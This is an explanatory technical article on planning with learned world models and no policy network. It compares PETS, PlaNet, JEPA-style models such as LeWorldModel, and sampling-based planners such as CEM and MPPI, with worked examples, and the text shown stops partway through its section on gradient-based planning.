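# Planning over learned world models without a learned policy

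## Background: world models, policies and planners

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Some AI systems learn a world model but don't learn how to choose actions. To act, such a system uses a search procedure, called a planner, that proposes many sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each with the world model, scores the outcomes against an objective and picks the sequence with the best score. The standard early examples are PETS, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), and PlaNet, from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019). Researchers still build such systems. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works from camera images and trains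 on a single GPU in a few hours.

The more familiar design is a learned policy, a function that takes an observation and outputs an action. Designers train it by rewarding good results or having it imitate demonstrations. A learned policy and a planner that uses a learned world model generalize differently and fail in different ways, and an engineer who wants to change the system's goal has to look for it in a different place in each.

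### A robot arm and a block

Suppose a robot arm has to push a T-shaped block across a table until the block covers an outline. Maes and colleagues test LeWorldModel on Push-T, a common robotics benchmark that is a two-dimensional version of this task.

The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, which here means the position, orientation and velocity of the arm and the block. An action is one short command to the motors. The reward is a number that measures how good a moment is, for instance the negative of the distance between the block and its outline. Control engineers usually minimize a cost, where others maximize a reward. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped, and "objective" covers both.

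A policy is a function that maps what the camera shows directly to a motor command, without forecasting the result. A value function estimates the total future reward obtainable from a state, which can differ from the current reward. If the block lies a centimetre from its outline but the arm is on the wrong side of it, the reward is already high, but the value is lower than it would be with the arm well placed, because the arm must first travel around the block. A world model takes the present state and a candidate command and predicts the result. Given a command to move two centimetres to the left, for example, it might predict that the block will slide a little and turn a few degrees. A separate objective determines whether that would be progress.

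Researchers write the whole problem as a Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The task is to choose actions so as to

$$\text{maximize}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big], \qquad s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

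The next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A world model is a learned approximation of $T$.

Moerland and colleagues define a model as *reversible* access to these dynamics. A real arm cannot undo a push that has knocked the block off the table, but a planner with a world model can simulate one push, return to the same starting state and try another, thousands of times before the arm moves.

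A single camera frame shows where a block is but not how fast it is sliding. Many world models therefore predict a latent state, a compact internal description of the situation. In LeWorldModel, an encoder network turns each frame into a short vector. A predictor network then takes the vectors for recent frames, together with an action, and outputs the vector for the next frame. The planner works with these vectors, so it doesn't have to generate images.

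### Two meanings of "reinforcement learning"

The term "reinforcement learning" has two common uses, and systems like PETS fit only the broader one. The broader use covers any method for the problem of collecting as much reward as possible in an environment whose dynamics the agent does not know. The narrower use covers only algorithms that train a policy or a value function from reward. A typical algorithm of this kind tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with good results become more likely.

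PETS addresses the problem but does not belong to the family. It starts with data from one trial under random control. Before each new trial, it fits neural networks to all the data so far, so that they predict the next state from the current state and action. Training produces only these predictive networks. PETS then uses them to plan its actions during the trial and adds the new observations to the data. Its designers supply the reward function as a formula, which the planner applies to predicted states. Reward influences the networks' weights only indirectly, because the planner steers toward states with high predicted reward and later data therefore come disproportionately from those states.

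Chua and colleagues classify PETS as reinforcement learning, calling it a "purely model-based deep RL algorithm", though they note in the same sentence that it lacks "even a parameterized policy". Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, reserve the term "RL" for methods that use reward information to train a policy function. They use "optimal control" for methods that have a dynamics model and explicitly search for the best actions at run time, including their own planner, PLDM. PLDM learns from a fixed set of recordings without rewards, whereas PETS gathers its own data, but both choose actions in the same way, so PETS is also optimal control by this definition. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues concede that the distinction is less clear when a system has to learn its dynamics, since many reinforcement learning methods approximate dynamic programming, a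 classical control technique.

Moerland and colleagues arrive at nearly the same classification by another test. They ask whether an algorithm stores a global solution, meaning a policy or value function for the entire state space, or only computes a local one around the current state and then discards it. They chose this test because AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, was hard to classify. It searches ahead using the known rules, like a planner, but it also trains a policy and a value function, and many researchers regard it as reinforcement learning. Classifying by the stored solution puts "planning over a learned model" outside model-based reinforcement learning, although their survey covers it anyway.

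Other authors mix the two uses of "reinforcement learning". *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as learning a policy, then obtains its policy by planning with a learned model. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues use the term for only one step of their method, in which they collect new data with the planner and retrain the model on it.

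The parties to this disagreement agree on how the systems work, and the label matters mainly for what readers may infer from it. If someone argues that reinforcement learning gives an agent some disposition because reward shaped the function that picks its actions, that argument does not apply to PETS merely because PETS is also called reinforcement learning.

### The loop of model-predictive control

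PETS, PlaNet and LeWorldModel all act by model-predictive control, or MPC. For the arm and the block, the loop has four steps:

1. Observe the scene and work out the current state or latent state.
2. Search for the sequence of the next $H$ actions whose predicted outcome scores best. The number $H$ is the planning horizon.
3. Execute the first action of that sequence, or the first few, and drop the rest.
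4. Observe what actually happened and plan again from there.

With $\hat f$ for the world model, $r$ for the reward function and hats for predicted states, the second step is the problem

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \;\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r(\hat s_k, a_k), \qquad \hat s_t = s_t,\quad \hat s_{k+1}=\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k).$$

Planners can't solve this problem exactly when $\hat f$ is a neural network, so they look for a good approximate solution. Nagabandi and colleagues generate random action sequences and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. PETS, PlaNet and LeWorldModel use the cross-entropy method, which samples new sequences around the best ones found so far. The objective can also be based on a goal instead of a reward. In LeWorldModel, an operator provides a picture of the goal, such as the block sitting in its outline, and the cost is the squared distance between the latent state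 of that picture and the latent state that the model predicts for the end of the plan.

Replanning at every step makes a rough model usable. If the model underestimates friction, the block stops short of its predicted position, but the next observation shows where it is, and the next plan starts from there. Within a single plan, nothing corrects the model's errors. Maes and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows and can lead the planner to choose poor actions. But a planner with a short horizon ignores everything beyond it, which is the main reason some later systems add a value function.

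The loop is much older than deep learning. In *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, Qin and Badgwell (2003) trace the idea to control theory of the 1960s and its first industrial uses to refineries and power plants in the 1970s. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, proposed one version as a doctoral topic in 1969. According to *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025), he was able to test it in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months, running the catalytic cracking unit without having to ask permission. Skogestad and Adams credit Cutler alone, while Qin and Badgwell credit Shell's engineers in general. Richalet and coworkers presented independent applications in 1976. These early controllers already took their models from data, by recording how a plant responded to test changes in its inputs,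 but the models were linear. Control engineers were trying neural networks in the same role by the 1990s. In 2017 Nagabandi and colleagues applied MPC with neural network models to standard benchmarks of deep reinforcement learning. They trained the networks on random movements of simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, using less than four hours of data for each robot, and MPC over those networks produced workable gaits. PETS followed a year later, with networks that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

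### What counts as "without a learned policy"

Formally, a policy is any rule that assigns actions to states, so a planner combined with its world model is also a policy. Hafner and colleagues write of PlaNet that they "implement the policy as a planning algorithm". Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, therefore use $\Pi_\theta$ for choosing actions by planning and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy network. "Without a learned policy" means without a policy network. A system qualifies if its designers trained no component to output actions or estimate long-run reward, so that every action comes from a search over predictions.

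A planner without a learned policy can still use other learned parts. PlaNet works from images and has no formula for computing rewards from them, so it trains a reward predictor on the rewards it has received. This predictor estimates the reward at a single step, whereas a value function estimates the total future reward, so PlaNet's planner has to add up the predicted rewards over its horizon. The source of the training data also doesn't affect whether a method has a learned policy. LeWorldModel's recordings may come from near-expert behaviour or from aimless exploration, and in both cases the network learns to predict the next latent state, not to reproduce the action.

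Among methods that learn a policy, Dreamer is the closest to those that plan without one. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's type of world model but replaced the search with a learned policy. Dreamer trains this policy and a value function, commonly called the "actor" and "critic" (as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), on trajectories that the world model generates. At run time, the world model still turns observations into latent states, but the policy chooses the action directly.

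*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses tree search to play games without access to the rules. Its model predicts rewards, a policy and a value function, all of which guide the search, and training shifts the policy toward the moves that the search selects. On Atari games, MuZero performed well even when it picked moves from the policy network alone. PETS has no policy network, so it cannot choose actions without its search.

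TD-MPC (Hansen et al.) is closer to PETS. It runs an MPC loop over sampled action sequences, but some of the samples come from a policy network, and a value function estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. The search can still discard the policy's samples if they score badly.

| System | Learned policy | Learned value function | Learned reward predictor | Source of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
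| PETS | no | no | no, formula given | search |
| PlaNet | no | no | yes | search |
| LeWorldModel | no | no | no, distance to a goal image | search |
| Dreamer | yes | yes | yes | policy |
| MuZero | yes | yes | yes | search guided by policy and value function |
| TD-MPC | yes | yes | yes | search guided by policy and value function |

A system can also move from one category to another. Nagabandi and colleagues began with an MPC controller that had no learned policy, trained a policy network to imitate it, and then improved the network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *LeWAM* (2026) trains latent dynamics and a policy together on a shared encoder, and the finished model can either act directly from the policy or start a search from the policy's proposals.

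## Learning to predict what actions will do

A world model learns from records of a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. Nobody has to mark whether the action was good, because training only compares the model's prediction with the recorded outcome. PETS predicts a robot's physical state directly. PlaNet predicts camera images and rewards through a latent state. PLDM, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict only the latent state.

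### PETS: a Gaussian over the next state

PETS controls simulated robots whose positions and velocities are available as numbers, so it needs no images. Each of its networks takes the current state and an action as input. Chua and colleagues replace joint angles with their sines and cosines, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree come out close together. The output is a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a variance for each component of the state. (The network actually predicts the change in the state, which PETS then adds to the current state.)

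The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next states. Without constants, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]^{\top}\Sigma_\theta^{-1}(s_n,a_n)\big[\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

The first part is the squared error divided by the predicted variance. A network could make it tiny by predicting an enormous variance everywhere, but the log-determinant penalizes this because it grows with the variance. For a single state component with an average squared error of $e^2$, the sum $e^2/\sigma^2+\log\sigma^2$ is lowest at $\sigma^2=e^2$. The loss therefore pushes the predicted variance toward the network's average squared error in that kind of situation. An ordinary squared-error loss amounts to fixing the variance at 1, which gives the planner no information about where the predictions are reliable.

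A prediction can be uncertain because the system is noisy or because the model has too little data. If the arm pushes the block a hundred times with the same command, the block may travel a slightly different distance each time because the motor's force varies. This noise is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. If the recordings contain no pushes from the left, the data do not determine what such a push will do, even if the result would be the same every time. This ignorance is called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Chua and colleagues point out that an exploring system that confuses the two may keep returning to noisy situations where there is nothing left to learn.

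The variance output estimates noise but not uncertainty from a lack of data, because the loss constrains the variance only at points in the training data. Elsewhere its value is arbitrary, and Chua and colleagues occasionally saw it fall to zero or grow toward infinity, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

PETS trains an ensemble of five networks to estimate the uncertainty that comes from missing data. Each network gets its own dataset, which PETS makes by drawing $N$ transitions with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. On average, a dataset omits about 37% of the transitions and repeats some of the others. The five networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but tend to diverge where data are missing, because nothing there forces them to agree. In an example from Chua and colleagues, networks trained on noisy samples from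 a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle, agree near the samples and diverge farther away.

For one state component and $B$ networks, with means $\mu_b$ and variances $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of the pooled prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{noise}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

PETS doesn't use this split to seek out unfamiliar states, which Chua and colleagues leave to future work. Disagreement among the five networks is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty due to limited data, since networks with the same architecture and overlapping data can all make the same mistake.

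Both parts of the design mattered. When Chua and colleagues compared versions of the model, the ensemble of Gaussian networks did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. A single network with point predictions did worst. A single Gaussian network ranked slightly above an ensemble of point predictors, so on these tasks modelling noise helped a little more than modelling the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

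### PlaNet: a latent state with a memory and a random part

PlaNet receives small colour images, 64 pixels on a side, along with the actions and rewards that accompanied them. It trains on stretches of 50 steps. A single image omits velocities, and in one of the tasks a cart can roll out of view, so the model has to carry information from one step to the next. Hafner and colleagues designed a recurrent state-space model for this, which divides the latent state in two:

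$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad s_t\sim p(s_t\mid h_t).$$

The deterministic part $h_t$ comes from a recurrent network with 200 units and acts as memory. The random part $s_t$ is a sample of 30 numbers from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on $h_t$. Two more networks take $h_t$ and $s_t$ as input and output an image and a reward, respectively. When an actual image $o_t$ is available, an encoder, $q(s_t\mid h_t,o_t)$, uses it together with $h_t$. The model thus has two distributions over $s_t$, a forecast from before the image arrives and a corrected version from afterwards.

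Ideally, training would maximize the probability that the model assigns to the recorded images, given the actions. Computing that probability means adding up the contributions of every possible sequence of latent states, which is infeasible with neural networks. Hafner and colleagues maximize a lower bound instead. The formula omits $h_t$ for brevity:

$$\ln p(o_{1:T}\mid a_{1:T})\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t\mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t})\,\|\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\big]}_{\text{forecast versus correction}}\Big).$$

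The derivation rewrites the sum over latent sequences as an average over the encoder's guesses, weighting each guess by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the encoder. It then moves the logarithm inside the average. By Jensen's inequality, this step cannot raise the value, so the result is a lower bound.

The reconstruction term measures how well the model can reconstruct the image from the latent state. Because the image distribution has a fixed variance, this term is the negative squared pixel error, up to constants. The reward predictor adds a term of the same form. Together, the two terms train the model to encode in the latent state the information it needs to reconstruct the image and predict the reward.

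The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the forecast and the version corrected using the image. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. Minimizing this term trains the dynamics by moving the forecast closer to the corrected version. It also discourages the encoder from storing details that the transition model cannot predict.

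Once the model is trained, the planner needs only the encoder, the transition model and the reward predictor, not the image decoder.

Hafner and colleagues tested each part of PlaNet's latent state by removing it. With only the random part, the agent did worse, presumably because random sampling at every step makes information harder to retain. Without the random part, it did not learn at all. The researchers suggest that the random part may help because the camera does not show all of the simulator's starting state, so the tasks look random to the agent even if the physics is not. They also suggest that the noise may favour action sequences that still work when the prediction is slightly off. PlaNet has a single model rather than an ensemble, so it lacks the disagreement signal that PETS gets from its five networks. Its random part can represent several possible futures, but it does not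 reliably show when the model lacks data for a situation.

The KL term trains the model to predict one step ahead, but a planner chains a dozen such predictions. Hafner and colleagues therefore devised latent overshooting, an additional loss that trains predictions several steps ahead. It helped some other model designs but slightly hurt PlaNet's, and the final version doesn't use it.

Training a model to predict images can improve planning even when the planner doesn't use the predicted images. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues compared five model designs on seven simulated tasks, using the same planner and no learned policy. Four designs predicted both images and rewards, and the fifth predicted only rewards. The reward-only design scored lowest or close to lowest on most tasks, even when all five trained on the same data. In a further experiment,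 performance rose with the number of pixels a model had to predict. A model can learn much more about a scene from an image than from a reward, which is a single number per step.

### Predicting features, and how to avoid collapse

Redrawing every pixel is expensive, and many pixels have no bearing on the task. PLDM, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel skip this step. They predict only latent states $z_t$, and the basic loss compares each prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes from the next frame:

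$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\big\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\big\|^2,\qquad z_{t+1}=\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}).$$

Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The name comes from Yann LeCun, a co-author of all three systems.

If the encoder and the predictor train together on this loss alone, they can reach zero error by having the encoder map every image to the same vector and the predictor always output that vector. This failure is called representation collapse. It makes the model useless for planning, because the goal image has the same vector as every other image and every plan appears to reach it. PETS and PlaNet avoid the problem because their targets are measured states, pixels and rewards, which training cannot change.

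**DINO-WM** (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also keeps its targets fixed. Its encoder is DINOv2, a vision model that Meta had already trained on more than 100 million images, and Zhou and colleagues never update it. The only parts of the world model they train are the predictor and a small network that encodes the actions. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and outputs a vector for each, which preserves the layout of the scene. When they used a single DINO vector for the whole image instead, success on Push-T fell by about half. They also train a decoder that turns predictions back into pictures for people to inspect, but they don't let its loss affect the predictor, because performance dropped when they did. A frozen encoder limits the world model to what DINOv2's features contain. The features are also bulky, with about 200 times as many vectors per frame as LeWorldModel uses, according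 to Maes and colleagues.

**PLDM** trains its encoder from scratch and adds terms to the loss that make collapse costly. Sobal and colleagues use five of them:

- A variance term penalizes any latent component whose standard deviation across a batch of recordings falls below a threshold. A constant encoder has a standard deviation of zero.
- A covariance term penalizes correlations between components. Otherwise the encoder could satisfy the variance term by copying one signal into all of them.
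- A second variance term applies the same threshold over time within a recording. Without it, the encoder could capture only things that differ between recordings, such as the layout of a maze, and miss the agent moving through it.
- An inverse-dynamics term trains a small network to recover the action from two consecutive latent states, which is impossible if the two are identical.
- A smoothness term penalizes large jumps between consecutive latent states. By itself this would favour collapse, so it depends on the others.

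PLDM also differs in how far ahead it predicts during training. It encodes the first frame and then runs the predictor on its own outputs for 16 steps, with a loss at every step. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel give the predictor the true latent states at each step, a technique called teacher forcing. This is simpler, but the predictor never trains on its own imperfect predictions, which it has to use as inputs during planning.

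Each additional term needs a weight, and Sobal and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each dataset. Maes and colleagues, who count one more term in PLDM's released code, tried 256 combinations of weights on Push-T and still saw noisy, uneven training. Their comparison shows that PLDM needs a lot of tuning, but it may understate how well PLDM can perform when carefully tuned, because they designed the competing system and used a single setting of PLDM's weights for all their environments.

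**LeWorldModel** replaces all of these terms with one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

SIGReg, short for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer, pushes the latent states in a batch toward a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing for such a shape directly is hard in 192 dimensions. SIGReg instead projects the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values $h$ along each direction follow a bell curve. For each direction it computes the Epps–Pulley statistic,

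$$T(h)=\int w(t)\,\Big|\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{ith_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt,$$

and then averages over the directions. The sum inside is the characteristic function of the sample, a description of its distribution in terms of waves, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ determines how much each frequency counts. If all latent states are the same, the values along every direction form a single spike, and the statistic is large.

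Maes and colleagues describe this protection as provable. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that is Gaussian along every direction is Gaussian overall, and so has not collapsed. The guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many directions and a SIGReg value of zero, but in practice training balances SIGReg against the prediction loss. Success on Push-T was not very sensitive to this balance, staying above 80% for values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and dropping sharply only at 0.5.

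LeWorldModel did less well in Two-Room, where a dot moves through a door between two rooms. The dot's two coordinates describe almost the whole scene, and Maes and colleagues suspect that spreading so little information over a high-dimensional Gaussian distorts the latent space. But they could still recover the dot's position from the latent states almost perfectly, so the problem may be in the predicted dynamics or the planning.

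A latent state that has not collapsed can still lack information that a planner needs. Maes and colleagues tested this with probes, small models trained to estimate physical quantities from the latent states. On Push-T, a linear probe's estimates had a correlation with the true values of 0.99 for the block's position and 0.90 for its angle. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the correlation for the cube's rotation about its vertical axis was only 0.06. DINO-WM's features did little better, at 0.18. If the task is to turn the cube, distance to the goal in such a space gives a planner very little guidance.

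Maes and colleagues also tried adding an image-reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, and success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. This may not conflict with Babaeizadeh and colleagues' finding that models do better when they predict more pixels, because that study compared predicting images with predicting only rewards and did not test predicted features. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model needs a detailed target, which can be an image or a rich enough set of features.

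### Where the data come from

PETS and PlaNet collect most of their own data. PlaNet starts with five episodes of random actions. After every 100 training updates, it adds another episode to its dataset, choosing actions by planning with the partly trained model and adding some random noise.

Hafner and colleagues tested whether the model needed data collected by the planner by training a version on random actions alone. Data from the planner helped on all six tasks. The random version failed on three of them: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and making a two-legged robot walk. A robot that moves at random rarely stands up, so its recordings contain hardly any walking for a model to learn from.

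When a planner collects the data used to train its model, it is hard to tell good prediction from good data collection. Babaeizadeh and colleagues first let each of their model designs collect its own data, then retrained every design on the pooled data. The ranking changed, and one design that had done poorly on the walking task with its own data became the best of the five. They speculate that some errors are useful early on because a model that overestimates the reward in unfamiliar states causes the planner to visit them, which gives the next model better data. They stress that this is only one possible reading of their results.

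Zhou and colleagues object to the loop for another reason. A model trained this way is accurate mainly in the states that one task required, so a new task calls for retraining. DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel learn from fixed recordings without rewards, made before anyone chose the particular goals. The recordings must then cover the relevant situations from the start, because the system cannot go back and collect what is missing. They also come from very different kinds of behaviour:

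| Recordings | Size | How the actions were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, Sobal and colleagues | about 3 million steps in most datasets | at random, with or without a preferred direction |
| Mazes, Sobal and colleagues | 1 million steps | at random |
| Two-Room, Maes and colleagues | 10,000 episodes | by a noisy hand-written rule that heads for the door, then the target |
| Push-T, shared by DINO-WM and LeWorldModel | 20,000 episodes | by an expert |
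| Robot arm and cube, Maes and colleagues | 10,000 episodes | by a scripted rule from the benchmark |
| Reacher (two-joint arm), Maes and colleagues | 10,000 episodes | by a policy trained with reinforcement learning |

### Is the training "purely supervised"?

Supervised learning fits a function to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. All five systems train with losses of this kind or close to it. PETS is the clearest case because its targets are recorded states. Researchers usually call the JEPA systems self-supervised, because an encoder produces their targets. PlaNet trains on rewards, but only to predict them. Its loss doesn't favour actions that turn out well, so a step with a reward of zero is as useful an example as a step with a high one. Rewards still affect what PlaNet's latent state represents, because the reward predictor takes that state as input.

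The reward affects which data the model is trained on. If a designer changed PETS's reward from running forwards to running backwards, the network architecture and the loss would stay the same, but the planner would visit different states, so the networks would end up with different weights. "Purely supervised" therefore describes each round of fitting in PETS and PlaNet but not the whole process, because the objective helps determine what the model learns about.

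Systems that train on fixed recordings have no such feedback. Sobal and colleagues write that PLDM uses rewards "neither explicitly nor implicitly", which is fair for a model trained on random movements. The same claim would be too strong for LeWorldModel on the Reacher task, where a policy trained on reward produced the recordings. That policy determined which states appear in the data, and LeWorldModel's predictions are likely to be most accurate for those states, even though the model does not learn to imitate the policy.

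## Choosing actions by searching over predictions

Once a world model is trained, the planner has to find a good sequence of actions. With rewards turned into costs and a separate term for the final state, the planning problem from the MPC loop becomes

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} J(a_1,\dots,a_H)=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\ell(\hat s_k,a_k)+\phi(\hat s_{H+1}),\qquad \hat s_1=s_t,\quad \hat s_{k+1}=\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k).$$

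The running cost $\ell$ scores every step of the plan, and the terminal cost $\phi$ scores only the final state. PETS and PlaNet add up rewards at each step, so they use only the running cost, while LeWorldModel uses only the terminal cost. For a robot with six motors, a 12-step plan is 72 numbers, and computing $J$ for one plan takes 12 predictions, each of which uses the result of the one before.

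A small example shows how the search methods differ. A point starts at 0 on a line and should reach 3. The world model, which is correct here, is $x'=x+a$, and each action lies between −1 and 1. The cost is the squared distance to the target after three actions, so $J=(3-a_1-a_2-a_3)^2$. The best plan is (1, 1, 1), with a cost of zero, but a planner that can only try out sequences has to find it.

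### Random shooting

1. Draw $N$ action sequences at random.
2. Run each one through the world model and compute its cost.
3. Execute the first action of the cheapest sequence.

Suppose the planner draws six sequences:

| Candidate | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) | 0.6 | 5.76 |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.8) | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | 9.61 |
| (0.7, 1.0, 0.6) | 2.3 | 0.49 |
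| (0, −0.8, 0.2) | −0.6 | 12.96 |
| (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 1.4 | 2.56 |

The fourth sequence is the cheapest, so the planner executes 0.7.

Random shooting is easy to program and to run in parallel, and it cannot get stuck in a local optimum, because no draw depends on an earlier one. But good sequences become extremely rare as plans get longer. In the example, a uniformly random sequence ends within 0.5 of the target about once in 384 draws. If the target were at 6 and the plan had six actions, getting that close would take about 2.9 million draws on average.

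Chua and colleagues compared random shooting with the cross-entropy method on a simulated running robot, using the simulator in place of a learned model. Each method evaluated 2,500 action sequences per decision, and the cross-entropy method earned significantly more reward. Hafner and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method performed better on all six of PlaNet's tasks, but their comparison was less even because it evaluated 10,000 sequences per decision and random shooting evaluated only 1,000.

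### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each batch of samples to decide where to sample next:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. PlaNet uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every action.
2. Draw $N$ sequences from it and compute their costs.
3. Keep the best $K$, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread of the Gaussian to those of the elites.
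5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then execute the first action of the mean.

With the six candidates above and $K=2$, the elites are (0.9, 0.4, 0.8) and (0.7, 1.0, 0.6). Their mean is (0.8, 0.7, 0.7), which ends at 2.2 and has a cost of 0.64, slightly worse than the best candidate. The mean helps in the next round, when the planner samples around it instead of around zero. If the planner stops after one round, it executes 0.8, observes that the point is at 0.8, and plans three new actions to cover the remaining 2.2.

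CEM can narrow its search too early. The first actions of the two elites, 0.9 and 0.7, have a standard deviation of 0.1, so after one round the ideal value of 1.0 is two standard deviations from the mean. Keeping more elites slows this narrowing but also lets in worse plans. Hafner and colleagues varied the planner's settings, including the horizon, on a running task, again with the true simulator. Scores ranged from 132 to 837, and more candidates, more rounds and fewer elites all tended to help.

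The Gaussian has only one peak, so it handles two separate good solutions poorly. If an arm can go around an obstacle on the left or on the right, the elites may include both routes, and their mean then leads into the obstacle. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but this isn't guaranteed, and PlaNet acts on the final mean without scoring it first.

CEM also works poorly for very long plans and very large action spaces, though better than random shooting. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) names this as the main remaining limit of its planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on predicting human body movements, where every action has 48 components. At the longest horizon, CEM did worse than gradient-based planning with the same world model.

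### Model predictive path integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps every candidate but gives the cheap ones more weight. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) introduced it as a method that simulates many trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor. *Sampling at Scale* (2026) describes the algorithm in its simplest form:

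1. Take the current plan $u$ and add random noise $\epsilon^{(k)}$ to make $K$ variants.
2. Run each variant through the model to get its cost $J_k$.
3. Give each variant the weight
$$w_k=\frac{\exp(-J_k/\lambda)}{\sum_{r}\exp(-J_r/\lambda)}.$$
4. Change the plan to $u+\sum_k w_k\epsilon^{(k)}$. Because the weights add up to 1, this is the weighted average of the variants.
5. Execute the first action.

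The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost candidates. With $\lambda=1$, the weights in the example are 0.54 for (0.7, 1.0, 0.6), 0.39 for (0.9, 0.4, 0.8), 0.07 for (0.5, 0.6, 0.3), and less than 0.003 for each of the other three candidates. The weighted average is about (0.76, 0.74, 0.66), which ends at 2.16 and has a cost of 0.71. MPPI therefore executes the first action, 0.76, whereas CEM executed 0.8 and random shooting executed 0.7.

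At $\lambda=0.1$, the best candidate would get 96% of the weight, and MPPI would behave almost like random shooting. At a very high temperature, all candidates count equally, and the result is their plain average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.35), regardless of their costs. The right temperature depends on the scale of the costs, so engineers have to tune it for each task.

*Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2023) notes that, in theory, MPPI needs only a single weighted average to find the optimal solution if the sample is large enough, where "optimal" means matching an ideal distribution over plans. In practice, the required sample grows quickly with the number of action components. *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) added rounds that adapt the sampling distribution between averages, much as CEM does. This version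 controlled several simulated cars with fewer samples than MPPI, and its advantage grew with the number of action components.

Like CEM, MPPI has trouble when there are two routes around an obstacle, because averaging the left and right routes gives a path straight into the obstacle. But neither method needs derivatives, so the cost function can include sudden jumps, such as a large penalty for touching a wall.

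### Gradient-based planning

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost:

1. Start with some action sequence, often a random one.
2. Run it through the world model and compute its cost.
3. Differentiate the cost with respect to every action, working backwards through the chain of predictions.
4. Move each action a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeat from step 2.

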